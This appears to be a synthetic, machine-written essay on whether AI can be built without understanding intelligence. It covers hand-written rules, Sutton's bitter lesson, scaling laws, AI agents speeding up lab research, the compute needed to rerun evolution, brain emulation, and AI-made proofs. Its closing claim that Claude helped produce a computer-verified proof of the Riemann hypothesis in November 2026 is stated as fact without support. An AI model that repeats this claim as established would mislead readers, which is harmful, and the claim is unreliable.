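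He argued that intelligence consists of selecting the right answer, because producing answers is easy. An equation with 13 symbols, each chosen from 50, takes about 73 binary digits to write. If we read the collisions of air molecules as binary digits, the collisions in each cubic centimetre of air produce that equation more than 100,000 times a second, along with every other string of the same length.

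A designer can select more than she could alone by choosing something that selects for her. Ashby imagines a man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby had also built a machine that makes selections, the Homeostat, from four connected boxes, each with a needle. When a bystander upset the connections, the machine tried settings from a random table of about 300,000 combinations until all the needles settled in the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would succeed.

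In another paper, he applied the idea to chess and asked whether a mechanical player could outplay its designer. He concluded that it could, provided it used information from its own experience, so that the environment supplied part of the design. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already told the public that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer".

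Ashby's argument shows that such a machine is possible, but a blind search can take far too long. A computer that tested a million strings a second would need about 300 million years to try every string of 73 binary digits. If it could check each of the 13 symbols separately, it would need at most 650 tries. Ashby knew about this difficulty and discussed ways to cut the number of combinations. A builder therefore doesn't need a theory of how a good answer works, but does need a test that recognises one and some way to tell when a bad answer is getting better.

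### Rules written by hand

For much of the next thirty years, many AI researchers took the route that Turing had thought too slow. They interviewed experts and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Mycin, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged its treatments for ten cases of meningitis and found 65 per cent acceptable. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. Mycin could also list the rules behind any recommendation, so people could check each step of its reasoning.

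These programs were hard to extend. Digital Equipment Corporation saved a lot of money by using one called XCON to choose the parts for its customers' computers. But XCON grew to thousands of rules, which staff had to keep revising as products changed. They also had to make sure that a new rule did not interfere with the old ones, because writing every rule did not guarantee that they understood what the rules would do together. The Cyc project set out in 1984 to write down common sense, and decades of work on millions of statements did not produce a machine with general intelligence.

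Chess was the great success of writing human knowledge into programs by hand. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed scoring a position with a formula. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. Suppose White has one more knight than Black, two fewer pawns, one more isolated pawn and six more available moves. White's advantage is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1 points. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and assumes that each side will choose the best move for itself.

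IBM's Deep Blue used a much longer formula, with about 8,000 features, and examined some 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers could say what every part was for. So people have designed, from first principles, a machine that outplays every human, at least in a game with simple rules. But even its engineers usually could not predict its moves without running it.

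Learned systems later overtook hand-built chess programs. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and later deleted their hand-written code for scoring positions.

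In Go, nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring positions, because the value of a stone can depend on stones on the other side of the board. AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, yet it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Speech and language followed a similar course over a longer period. Some speech programs of the 1970s relied on what linguists knew about sounds and grammar. Statistical programs then replaced them, using recordings to estimate how likely one sound was to follow another. In 2011 Microsoft researchers put a deep neural network into such a program, and the share of words it got wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Translation went from hand-written dictionaries and grammars to statistics, and then to neural networks. When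 Google switched to a neural network in 2016, its human raters found about 60 per cent fewer errors on average than in its statistical system's translations.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), described a recurring pattern in this record in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off. Then someone else overtakes them with a simple method that improves as computers get cheaper. Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit.

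Sutton also called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe them. He comes close to accepting premise 2 while rejecting premise 3. If he is right, the difficulty of understanding a mind is a reason to build a machine that can learn its own contents.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people had merely moved their ingenuity somewhere else. Many image networks, for example, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector at every position in a picture. A detector covering three by three pixels has nine weights, while a neuron connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224-pixel picture has 50,176. People designed the networks this way because they knew that moving a cat to the left in a picture doesn't change what it is.

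Later work partly vindicated Sutton. In 2020, Google researchers trained an image network with much less of this built-in structure. It did worse than convolutional networks when both learned from about a million pictures, but better when both learned from 300 million. The human knowledge built into convolutional networks had substituted for data, which made it valuable when fewer pictures were available.

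Another weakness of the essay is that it relies on hindsight. We know today which general methods improved with more computing power, but in 1990 nobody could have used Sutton's rule to pick them out from the many available. Methods also improved alongside computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months.

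Language models only partly fit Sutton's approach. They use enormous computing power, as he recommends, but learn mostly from what people have written. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that training on human writing was also a way of putting in human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

### Predicting progress without explaining it

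In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computing power. Developers use such curves, called scaling laws, to decide what to build.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known version in 2022, using more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion weights. If N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, their formula is

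loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model was, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the added loss from having too few weights, and the third is the added loss from having too little data.

DeepMind already had a model, Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.993. Hoffmann's team looked for a better way to use roughly the same computing power. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for size rises by 0.03 but the penalty for data falls by 0.09, so the predicted loss is 1.937. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored over 67 per cent, against 60 for Gopher.

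The Chinchilla team calculated an improvement in advance and then achieved it, using a formula that contains nothing about how either model works. The formula's constants were also wrong. Epoch AI researchers refitted the curve in 2024 and got different constants, which cut Chinchilla's predicted advantage by about half.

By Feynman's test, the formula gives a little understanding of one quantity, the loss. No one can work out from the formula whether a model with a loss of 1.937 can do long division. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but said in its 2023 report that some abilities remained hard to predict. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the curves are so smooth, but have not agreed on one.

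### What the builders did understand

Other parts of the recipe came from theory. The most important is backpropagation, the procedure for working out which way to adjust each weight. It uses the chain rule of calculus to do this for every weight in one pass forwards and one pass backwards, which together take about as much computation as three runs of the network. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would also work, but with a billion weights it would take a billion runs for each example. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Backpropagation also avoids Turing's problem with rewards, since every example yields a separate correction for every weight.

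The 2017 transformer contains a smaller piece of reasoning of the same kind. Its attention step scores how much one word should draw on another by multiplying 64 pairs of numbers and adding the results. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of 8, the square root of 64. The network then uses exponentials to turn the scores into shares of attention, so a word that scores 8 points higher than another gets about 3,000 times its share. Nearly all the attention would go to one word, and the network would learn very slowly because small changes in its weights would hardly affect the result. The designers therefore divided every score by 8, which reduces that ratio to 2.7.

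Theory has also replaced some trial and error. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Training takes too long if the rate is too low and breaks down if it is too high. The best rate used to change with the size of the network, so developers had to guess it for models too expensive to train twice. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of very wide networks to derive how to adjust the settings so that the best learning rate stays about the same at every width. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size. Tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once.

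But many improvements came without a correct explanation. Batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range during training, became standard after 2015. Its inventors thought it worked by stopping each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers learned. In 2018, researchers at MIT deliberately added such shifts to networks that used batch normalisation, and the networks still trained nearly as well. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, tested several new versions of one of its layers in 2020 and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

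### Was Hsu right about systematic improvement?

In 2015, Hsu doubted that AI could be improved systematically, rather than by luck, without deeper understanding. His Nautilus essay quotes a similar concern from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that understanding neural networks in full generality "tests the limits of the human mind".

If he meant understanding of the learned mechanism, he was wrong. Language models improved enormously over the next eleven years, while researchers could explain only fragments of how any of them worked. Developers made this progress systematically rather than by luck, as plant breeders did before anyone knew about genes. They ran many cheap trials, kept whatever helped, and used scaling laws to predict how the largest models would perform.

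If he meant a theory of the recipe, he was partly right. Backpropagation made the search possible, because today's computing power could not train a large language model by changing one weight at a time. But people also made steady progress with recipes they explained wrongly or not at all. The theory that builders needed was also well within the reach of humans whose genes nobody had selected or edited.

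Hsu's later remarks suggest that he has moved some way towards this view. In 2025 he published a theoretical physics paper and said that its main idea had come from OpenAI's GPT-5, though other physicists criticised the result. On the podcast in 2026, he described architecture research as close to brute force. He did not formally withdraw the 2015 argument in either statement, and he could still defend a weaker form of it. Since 2015, companies have been able to multiply their spending on computing power repeatedly. If that growth slows before machines can do everything people want, brute force will achieve less and theory may matter more.

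### AI systems that do AI research

Builders can now also substitute AI agents for their own understanding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents speed up its researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

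Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different set of measures, with companies publishing how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic produced its first figure. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them by type. Its own model, Claude, then studied how people did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work was automated. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

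A model may overrate its own contribution, and a share of tasks shows little about which ones mattered. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at results instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

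A doubling of progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and from experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that number, so four to nine times.
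3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Tadepalli (2026) challenges the second step in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, progress could be 3.5 times faster with either ten times the labour alone or four times the labour and three times the computing power. He attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli is discussing computing power for experiments, so they could both be right.

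Either explanation counts against the idea that human intelligence sets the pace of AI progress. If Cotra is right, machines are doing work that people would otherwise have had to do. If Tadepalli is right, companies are getting much of their progress by running more experiments, the kind of search Ashby described. Machines have also taken on more of this work in months than gene editing could in decades.

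Human limits could still matter in the work that people still do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. Those parts include deciding which experiments are worth running. Turing expected this kind of judgement to make his method faster than evolution. People's lead in it has been shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April.

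These figures don't measure whether the agents understand the networks they help to improve. An agent can find a better learning rate by trying a thousand, without understanding why it works better. People may also come to understand less of the recipe than they do now, because they learned much of what they know about it while designing it. If agents design the next recipes, someone will have to study those designs afterwards, as researchers already do with the mechanisms that networks learn.

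## Computing estimates: simulating evolution or copying a brain instead

AI companies look for better training recipes by varying ones that already work. With far more computing power, someone might start from almost nothing and simulate evolution until intelligent creatures appeared. They might also copy a human brain into a computer, without a search. Neither approach needs a theory of intelligence, so premise 3 is false if either is practical. Whether either is practical depends mostly on how much computing, scanning and checking it would take.

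### The cost of rerunning evolution

A program that simulated evolution would make random changes to artificial genomes, grow a brain from each genome, test how well the resulting creature did, and breed from the most successful. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, expected the testing to use most of the computing power, because it means running every creature's brain. They therefore estimated the cost by multiplying three numbers:

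- **Neurons alive at any moment.** The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴. Allowing ten times as many for all animals together gives 10²⁵.
- **Operations per neuron per second.** An operation is one addition or multiplication. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 a second.
- **Time.** Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.

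The product is 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. The middle number is the least certain. A model that tracks the electrical currents in a neuron needs 1.2 million operations a second, and one that also divides the neuron into many compartments needs at least a thousand times more. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units need far fewer. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a simulation that finishes in a year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in total. The bottom of their range looks too low, since their inputs give about 10³⁴ per second even with the models that need the fewest operations.

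Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a lower figure by assuming that our typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. She multiplied 10²¹ animals by 10,000 operations per second each and by 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Her total is about 3,000 times smaller than the one based on Shulman and Bostrom's simple neuron model. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so she counts about a thirtieth as many neurons. She also gives each neuron about a thirtieth as many operations and covers a third as much time. Other estimates are closer to hers. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) puts the world's neurons at 10²³ to 10²⁴, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests an energy-based upper bound of 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ operations.

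Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Many strong models needed less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic says that most of the models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations.

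| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Largest training runs of 2026 (forum estimate) | 10²⁷ |
| Evolution, with worm-like ancestors (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, with simple neuron models (Shulman and Bostrom's inputs) | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Evolution, with the most detailed neuron models (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Even Cotra's figure for evolution is nearly 80 trillion times the computing used in the largest training run. By her numbers, the world's animals did as much computing in about two minutes as that run did in total.

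Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, companies would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years. But much of the growth came from higher spending, which cannot keep rising for that long. Shulman and Bostrom found that ordinary computer hardware improves tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10⁴¹ operations on a fixed budget would take more than 90 years. A full simulation of evolution is therefore not a practical alternative to understanding intelligence.

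### Short cuts, and the price of a world

Engineers simulating evolution would not have to copy its waste. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence and often worked against it, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, with a series of steadily harder tests. They could also use smaller populations and keep clever creatures from dying by bad luck before they could breed.

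Shulman and Bostrom think such measures could save many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but say nobody knows whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. Bringing Cotra's figure down to the size of today's largest runs would take 14, so savings of 5 or 10 would fall short, while 25 would be more than enough.

The computation needed could also be higher, because a brain needs an environment to react to. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra counted the computation for neurons but not for the world around them. He does not know how detailed that world would have to be. His low-end example is the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer that does about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second.

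Suppose every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface had a computer of that kind. The computers, about 5 × 10¹² of them, would do 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a second, only a quarter of what Cotra allows for the brains. But each square would hold about 200 million of her worms, leaving 2,500 operations a second for each worm's body and surroundings, which is very little for a creature that has to push through soil and find food. At the other extreme, Shulman and Bostrom say that simulating every physical detail would be utterly infeasible. They doubt this would be necessary, since a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature.

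### Would evolution succeed a second time?

Both estimates assume that one rerun of evolution would be enough. Hsu likewise starts from the fact that brute force worked once. But we can't infer from that success that evolution tends to produce intelligence, because we would observe a success however unlikely it was. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a million, everybody able to think about the question would still live on one of those planets. An engineer who had to simulate a million planets would need 10⁴⁷ operations instead of 10⁴¹.

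Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people but don't yet know your room number.

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Heads and tails are then equally likely, because you would find yourself in a room either way. If you learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, since everyone would have such a room after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails.

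The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many observers exist. On this assumption, tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes heads and tails equally likely.

On the self-indication assumption, we should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because far more observers like us would exist if it were fairly easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that we should stay almost certain even if we had very strong biological evidence to the contrary, which many people find hard to accept. On the self-sampling assumption, our ancestors becoming intelligent is no evidence at all, because every observer would find this about their own ancestors, so we need evidence that not every observer would find.

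Other animals provide some evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Our own ancestors had to evolve it for us to be here, but octopuses did not. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and they developed good memories and the use of tools after that split. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food, without any training. So getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably did not take extraordinary luck. The step from there to human intelligence still could have, since only our own line is known to have taken it.

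The timing of evolution also suggests a limit on how many unlikely steps led to human intelligence. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that the last one comes within the first 80 per cent of that period is 0.8ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through, since the Earth is 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another billion or so. For seven hard steps the chance of being that early is 21 per cent, but for 100 it is about one in five billion. So our history may include a few extremely lucky steps, but probably not hundreds.

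A few improbable steps in evolution would be enough to make a blind rerun hopeless. They matter less to an engineer who can study what evolution produced. If the first neurons were a fluke, for example, she can start with neurons. Networks of very simple units now write programs and prove theorems, although Shulman and Bostrom worried that simple models of neurons, which are more complex than these units, might leave out something essential.

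Language models learn from the writing of humans, who had already evolved intelligence, so their success is not clean evidence that intelligence is easy to find. AlphaZero is cleaner evidence because it studied no human games, but people gave it the rules, and skill at chess is much narrower than general intelligence.

### Why ordinary training costs so much less

Training is also a search, for a good set of weights, but backpropagation guides it. In evolution, a change is tested only after it occurs, by whether the creature does better.

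Following a gradient is far more efficient than testing random changes. A random direction in N dimensions has a component of about 1 ÷ √N along any given line. In a network with a trillion weights, a small random change to all of them therefore typically moves the network only about a millionth as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same size, and half of such changes go the wrong way. Testing a million random changes and keeping the best one raises the figure to only about five millionths. Backpropagation finds the best direction with far less computing than those million tests. Real evolution is more efficient than this random search, because a genome has far fewer parts to adjust than a trillion weights and sexual reproduction can combine improvements that arose in different animals.

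Evolution and training also search for different things. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections. That is less than one bit for every 16,000 connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. Evolution found something closer to a training recipe, and each child's brain then learns most of the details. Cotra estimates that this learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, less than a thousandth of the largest training run. She also calculates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading.

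So evolution's recipe is still better than ours in at least one respect, because it makes brains that learn a lot from little experience. People have been making up for their poorer recipes with more data and computing power, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest. They have also improved the recipes much faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that better methods made training about three times as efficient each year, whereas she had assumed a yearly gain of about 30 per cent.

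Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would need as much computing as evolution, and an 80 per cent chance that less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. Her forecast for AI's arrival was still too late, mainly because of the error about methods. Such estimates are useful as upper limits, but they are poor guides to how much computing a well-guided search will need.

### How to copy a brain

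Hsu thought that intelligent programs were rare and that people had little idea how to find them. A human brain already runs one, and researchers might be able to copy the brain without working out why it is intelligent. Copying it would take four stages.

1. **Scanning.** A laboratory preserves a dead brain, cuts it into extremely thin slices and photographs each one with an electron microscope.
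2. **Mapping.** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the points where neurons connect. People then correct its mistakes. The finished wiring map is a connectome.
3. **Modelling.** Researchers choose equations for how neurons respond to signals. In a common simple version, a neuron adds up what it receives, slowly loses the total as if through a leak, and sends a pulse when the total reaches a threshold.
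4. **Validation.** They compare the model with recordings of living brains and with the animal's behaviour.

The modelling stage is the hardest to do without theory, because a wiring map does not fully show how strong each connection is, how that strength changes with learning, or which chemicals drift between neurons that do not touch. Modellers have to decide which of these details matter. Without a theory to guide them, they can only include as much as possible and test the result.

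### The worm: a map since 1986

In 1986, John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, nobody has a model that does everything the worm does.

In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton University used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what models based on the wiring had predicted, partly because some neurons send chemical signals that bypass the synapses. A model built from the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models built from the wiring map.

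Models that add more biology do better. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that worm models with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. In one, published by a Beijing team in 2024, the worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. But the team modelled only 136 of the worm's neurons and adjusted the connections until the activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the zigzag is partly a prediction and partly a result of fitting. Real worms also learn, for instance to avoid the smell of bacteria that made them ill, but this model does not.

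### The fruit fly: a map since 2024

In October 2024, a large consortium published a full map of one adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and the signal reached the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which neurons take part in cleaning the antennae. When the researchers checked such predictions against experiments on real flies, about 90 per cent were right. They also shuffled the strengths of the connections to see how much the real strengths mattered. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* concludes that the fly's anatomy alone determines much of what the model does.

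This result was much better than the worm's history would suggest. But the tests covered only short chains of neurons from a sense organ to a muscle, where wiring probably matters most. The model had no body and could not learn, and its neurons stayed silent until the researchers stimulated it. It could not predict that a hungry fly responds to sugar more eagerly than a fed one, because nothing in it represented hunger.

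Janne Lappalainen and colleagues filled some of the gaps with ordinary training. They built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-sensing system, left the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses as adjustable numbers, and used gradients to adjust these numbers until the network could detect movement in videos. The activity of its neurons agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies, although the team had not trained it on any recordings from flies. This method required knowing what the circuit is for, and nobody can state the purpose of a whole human brain as a training objective.

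Researchers can't yet check a complete emulation of even a fly's brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single neurons, so there is nothing to compare a complete model with. The report names a lack of data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle.

### From flies to people

According to the same report, faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates three to eight years for the fruit fly and the young zebrafish.

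Mammal brains are much harder to map, and a mouse's has about 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives the costs from a 2023 plan by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, to map a mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, at a cost of $200 to $300 million. Correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.

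At those prices, proofreading a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would cost at least 8 trillion dollars. The same twenty microscopes would need more than 6,000 years, even if a human neuron took no longer to scan than a mouse's. But the price per neuron is falling. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it at about 16,000 dollars for the worm in 1986 and projects about one dollar by 2030. Its budgets are 1 billion dollars for a whole mouse brain, or about 14 dollars per neuron, and 100 billion for a human brain, or a little over one dollar per neuron.

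The savings would have to come mainly from proofreading. One idea is to make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so that a computer can match fragments of the same neuron. Another is to swell the brain tissue with a gel until cheaper light microscopes can resolve the fine detail. AI systems could also correct more of the errors. Progress in ordinary AI may therefore make brain emulation affordable, though fewer people may need it by then.

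Running the copy looks easier than making it. With the simple neuron model, simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single advanced AI chip nominally runs that fast, though moving the signals between so many neurons would take many chips. Modelling the electrical currents raises the figure to about 10¹⁷, and dividing each neuron into compartments raises it to at least 10²⁰, which would take 100,000 such chips or more. Researchers have already run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters. The size of these simulations shows that the hardware is nearly ready, but they did not copy any person's wiring.

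An accurate emulation would start with the abilities of the person scanned, so it would not by itself exceed the limits of human intelligence. But its owners could copy it and run the copies faster. A thousand copies of an outstanding mathematician, each thinking ten times as fast as the original, would add greatly to the world's research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply more trusted human thinking while people develop advanced AI. They might come too late for that. No one has yet mapped even a mouse brain, while ordinary AI training is already far ahead and companies can repeat it with better methods every few months.

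### Intelligence without an explanation

If people simulated evolution until it produced a working mind, they would have a complete record of how it arose but no explanation of how it thinks. Developers of language models are in roughly the same position now. The people running the simulation might know even less, because people choose the architecture and objective of a neural network, while nearly everything in the simulated brain would have evolved.

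The makers of a brain emulation would need to know how neurons and synapses behave, but not why connecting them in a particular way lets a brain follow an argument. Asking the emulated person would not tell them, since she would know no more about her own neurons than anybody else does. They could record and change every simulated neuron, which would make experiments far easier than on a living brain, but Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their microprocessor and it was not enough to explain how the chip worked.

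Lack of understanding would matter most when people tried to improve the copied brain, and emulation doesn't answer this part of Hsu's argument. Without a theory, people could run the copy faster, make more copies, or alter the brain at random and keep whatever helped. Random alteration would repeat evolution's method on a mind that might suffer from the failures. Hsu expected ethics to limit such tinkering once machines reached human level, and asked whether rebooting a being with memories is like rebooting an operating system.

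## Observation of AI-made proofs: which ones people have understood

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code. Within a day, other people had confirmed by computer that it was correct, but nobody could explain it. No human had read it through, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

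Proofs are a good test of whether people can understand what machines discover, because a computer can verify a proof before anyone understands it. When people can't follow other AI output, such as a business plan, they often can't tell whether it is too deep for them or wrong.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

The first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000. Anybody can check this by adding them, but the addition does not show why the total is so neat. Square tiles can show the reason. Placing three tiles around two sides of a single tile makes a two-by-two square, adding five more makes a three-by-three square, and so on, so the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Someone who understands this knows without adding that the first 2,000 come to 4,000,000, which is the kind of prediction Feynman's test requires.

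Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called a kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whatever the proof's subject or length.

Checking can also show people what they have not understood. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026) describes his 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he rewrote it in Lean with the help of AI agents, he had to state each claim separately, and saw that the whole argument depended on a claim he had never proved.

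### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million is at most about 550, and for larger numbers this limit grows only slightly faster than their square root. The original hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes points on a plane as inputs. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

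In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose there were a zero to the right of the line. Then a certain weighted sum over the primes would sooner or later rise above a known limit.
2. The proof builds a large family of automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and estimates a volume connected with them from above and from below. The two estimates are compatible only if the sum stays under the limit.
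3. So there are no zeros to the right of the line, and a known symmetry of the zeta function rules out the left.

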